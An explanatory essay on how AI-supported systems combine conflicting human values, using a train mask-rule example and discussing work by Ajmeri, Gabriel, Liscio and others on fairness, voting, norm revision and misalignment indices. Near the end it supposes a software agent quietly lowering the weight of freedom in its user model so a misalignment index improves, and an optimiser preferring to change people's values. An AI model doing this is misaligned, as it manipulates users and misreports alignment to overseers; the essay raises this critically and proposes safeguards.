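The clustering method in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* also produces several value systems instead of one. In a firefighting simulation, the value systems it learned matched about 97 per cent of the agents' overall preferences in new comparisons, against 92 per cent for an earlier method. In a driving simulation, it summarised agents with 14 different value systems in four to six groups and still matched 91 per cent of their preferences, against 89 per cent for the earlier method.

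All of these agents were simulated, and each value meant the same thing to all of them. Even so, in the driving simulation the method matched only 75 per cent of their judgements about comfort. The tests therefore provide little evidence about a dispute in which people disagree about what freedom means.

### Why no formula settles which method is fair

Each way of combining the passengers' weights has a reasonable principle in its favour. The midpoint is a bad choice if the number of people on each side should matter. The median is a bad choice if the result should also reflect how far away the minority is, because it would be 0.9 whether the third passenger answered 0.1 or 0.8. But the median is better than the other two if nobody should gain by exaggerating.

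We can prove mathematically which method of combining values satisfies which principle, but not which principle matters most. People who disagree about masks may disagree about that too. A designer could ask everyone for their preferred p and take the average, but people could then dispute the choice of the average over the median. Tzeng and Dignum therefore describe combining values as fundamentally a normative and social choice problem, not merely an optimisation problem.

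Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, concludes more generally that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral principles. Gabriel considers three possible sources of such principles: beliefs that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights; principles people would choose without knowing their own position in society; and social choice, which includes voting.

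*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on this view, adds that people's claims can differ in strength, and that fairness requires respecting each claim in proportion to its strength. It proposes using some randomness to do this. Suppose a lung patient's claim to a train with compulsory masks is three times as strong as another passenger's claim to one without. Three trains in four might then require masks. A published timetable would be better than a lottery at the platform, since the patient needs to know which train is safe.

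### Voting, deliberation and contestation

A vote is quick and people already understand it, but it isn't neutral between the methods. If the three passengers vote on the weight of safety, 0.9 beats any other number by two votes to one, so a majority vote gives the same answer as p = 1. Low turnout is another problem. Abia Alonso and colleagues report that 137,622 people, about 6.5 per cent of residents, voted on Paris's participatory budget in 2023, and that low participation tends to favour wealthier citizens.

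Deliberation can change people's preferences before anyone counts them. Passengers might discover that most opponents of the mask rule object only to wearing masks on empty trains, and that a small exception would satisfy them. Abia Alonso and colleagues note that discussion can also produce agreement on what the disputed concepts mean, which makes it easier to combine values. But groups are prone to groupthink and polarisation, the result depends on who takes part, and a citizens' panel can include only a few people.

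Contestation lets people challenge a rule or an estimate of their values after a decision. Liscio and colleagues want explicit channels for dissent. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that people could also test a norm by breaking it in low-risk ways and explaining why, which gives the authority feedback. But someone has to decide which violations are low-risk. A passenger who takes off a mask to make a point may face little risk but endanger the lung patient in the next seat.

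Some people will still object. Osman and d'Inverno observe that a person whose values conflict strongly enough with the group's may leave it. It is easy to leave an online forum but hard to give up the only train to work, so a procedure for a railway needs to give objectors more protection.

These procedures give people who lose a reason to accept the decision, because those people could take part in it and can reopen the question. A designer's choice of p gives them no such reason. Still, none of the procedures proves that the chosen rule is right.

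### Changing the norms or the values

A fair decision can still become outdated. Ajmeri and colleagues propose two ways to restore equilibrium. In norm revision, the organisation changes its norms. In value reflection, members reconsider how they rank their values or become aware of a priority they hadn't noticed.

They argue that a system needs to adapt its norms and also let its members reconsider their values. If only the norms adapt, the organisation may keep changing them to meet passing or idiosyncratic demands, and they may have to become more and more rigid or complicated. Circumstances, norms and values also change at different speeds. An infection wave may pass in weeks while a rule takes months to revise, so the revised rule could arrive when nobody needs it.

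The organisation needs a measure of misalignment to decide when to act. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest looking at patterns of violations, complaints, falling trust, and how people feel about enforcement. Indices would then summarise the misalignment of individuals, groups and the whole system, and track it over time.

A compliance rate alone doesn't show whether people agree with a rule or fear being punished for breaking it. If mask-wearing falls from 95 per cent of passengers on trains with inspectors to 40 per cent on trains without, most passengers probably don't accept the rule, but if it falls only to 93 per cent, they probably do.

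An index for the whole system also brings back the problem of how to combine different people's misalignment into one number. Suppose 90 passengers have a misalignment of 0.1 and ten have 0.9. The average is 0.18, the same as if all 100 had a mild misalignment of 0.18. Ajmeri and colleagues want the index to account for minorities, but the question of how much weight to give them is the same dispute as the choice of p.

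They also describe two tipping points. At the first, changes in people's values trigger a revision of the norms. This can happen after people lose confidence that the organisation can protect their safety and stop complying. At the second, a norm permanently changes people's values because they come to accept it as their own.

A hypothetical train shows why the first could be hard to predict. Of 100 passengers, 40 always wear a mask, and the other 60 do so only while at least 70 people on the train are masked. If members of the second group give up masks for good one by one, the number of masks falls gradually from 100 to 70. When one more person stops, the remaining 29 in that group stop as well, leaving only 40 masks. Persuading that one person to wear a mask again would bring the number to 41, still below the 70 needed for the other 29 to resume.

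Ajmeri and colleagues describe problems worth working on, but they report no results. They give no formula for any of the indices, and they have not simulated a system or located a tipping point. They presented the paper in a conference track for new ideas.

### Agreement by changing people

Ajmeri and colleagues write of "influencing the values" of a system's members, which is worrying because equilibrium requires only that norms and values match. An authority can therefore reach equilibrium either by repealing an unpopular mask rule or by persuading everyone to like the rule. Ajmeri and colleagues also suggest that organisations include misalignment in what they optimise. An optimiser would then choose the easier option, and messaging a million passengers may well be easier than changing a law.

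Changing people's minds through pressure, repetition or selective information is a problem. But a passenger who opposes masks may change their mind after reading good evidence or talking to the lung patient, and a system should not prevent this. One reasonable test is whether people would still accept their new values if they knew exactly how the system had produced them.

As safeguards, Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to be controlled, transparent and auditable, to involve the person, and to preserve autonomy and pluralism. But the software agent is supposed to consult its user "when necessary", and the agent itself may decide when that is. Without telling the user, it could lower the weight of freedom in its model of them until the model fits the norms. The index would then improve even though the user had changed nothing.

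Liscio's *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* proposes that people construct their value preferences at the moment of decision. If that is right, there may be no fixed earlier preference to compare with, which makes undue influence harder to detect. The wording and timing of an agent's questions also matter more, since they could help create the preference the questions are meant to discover.

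An index can also improve because people leave. In the earlier example, if the ten most dissatisfied passengers, who might include the lung patient, stop taking the train, average misalignment falls from 0.18 to 0.1, although the railway has done nothing for them.

An organisation could guard against some of this by reporting separately how much of any improvement came from changes in the norms, in members' values, and in membership. It could also keep a dated record, which members' agents can't edit, of what people said they valued, and ask those who left why they did.
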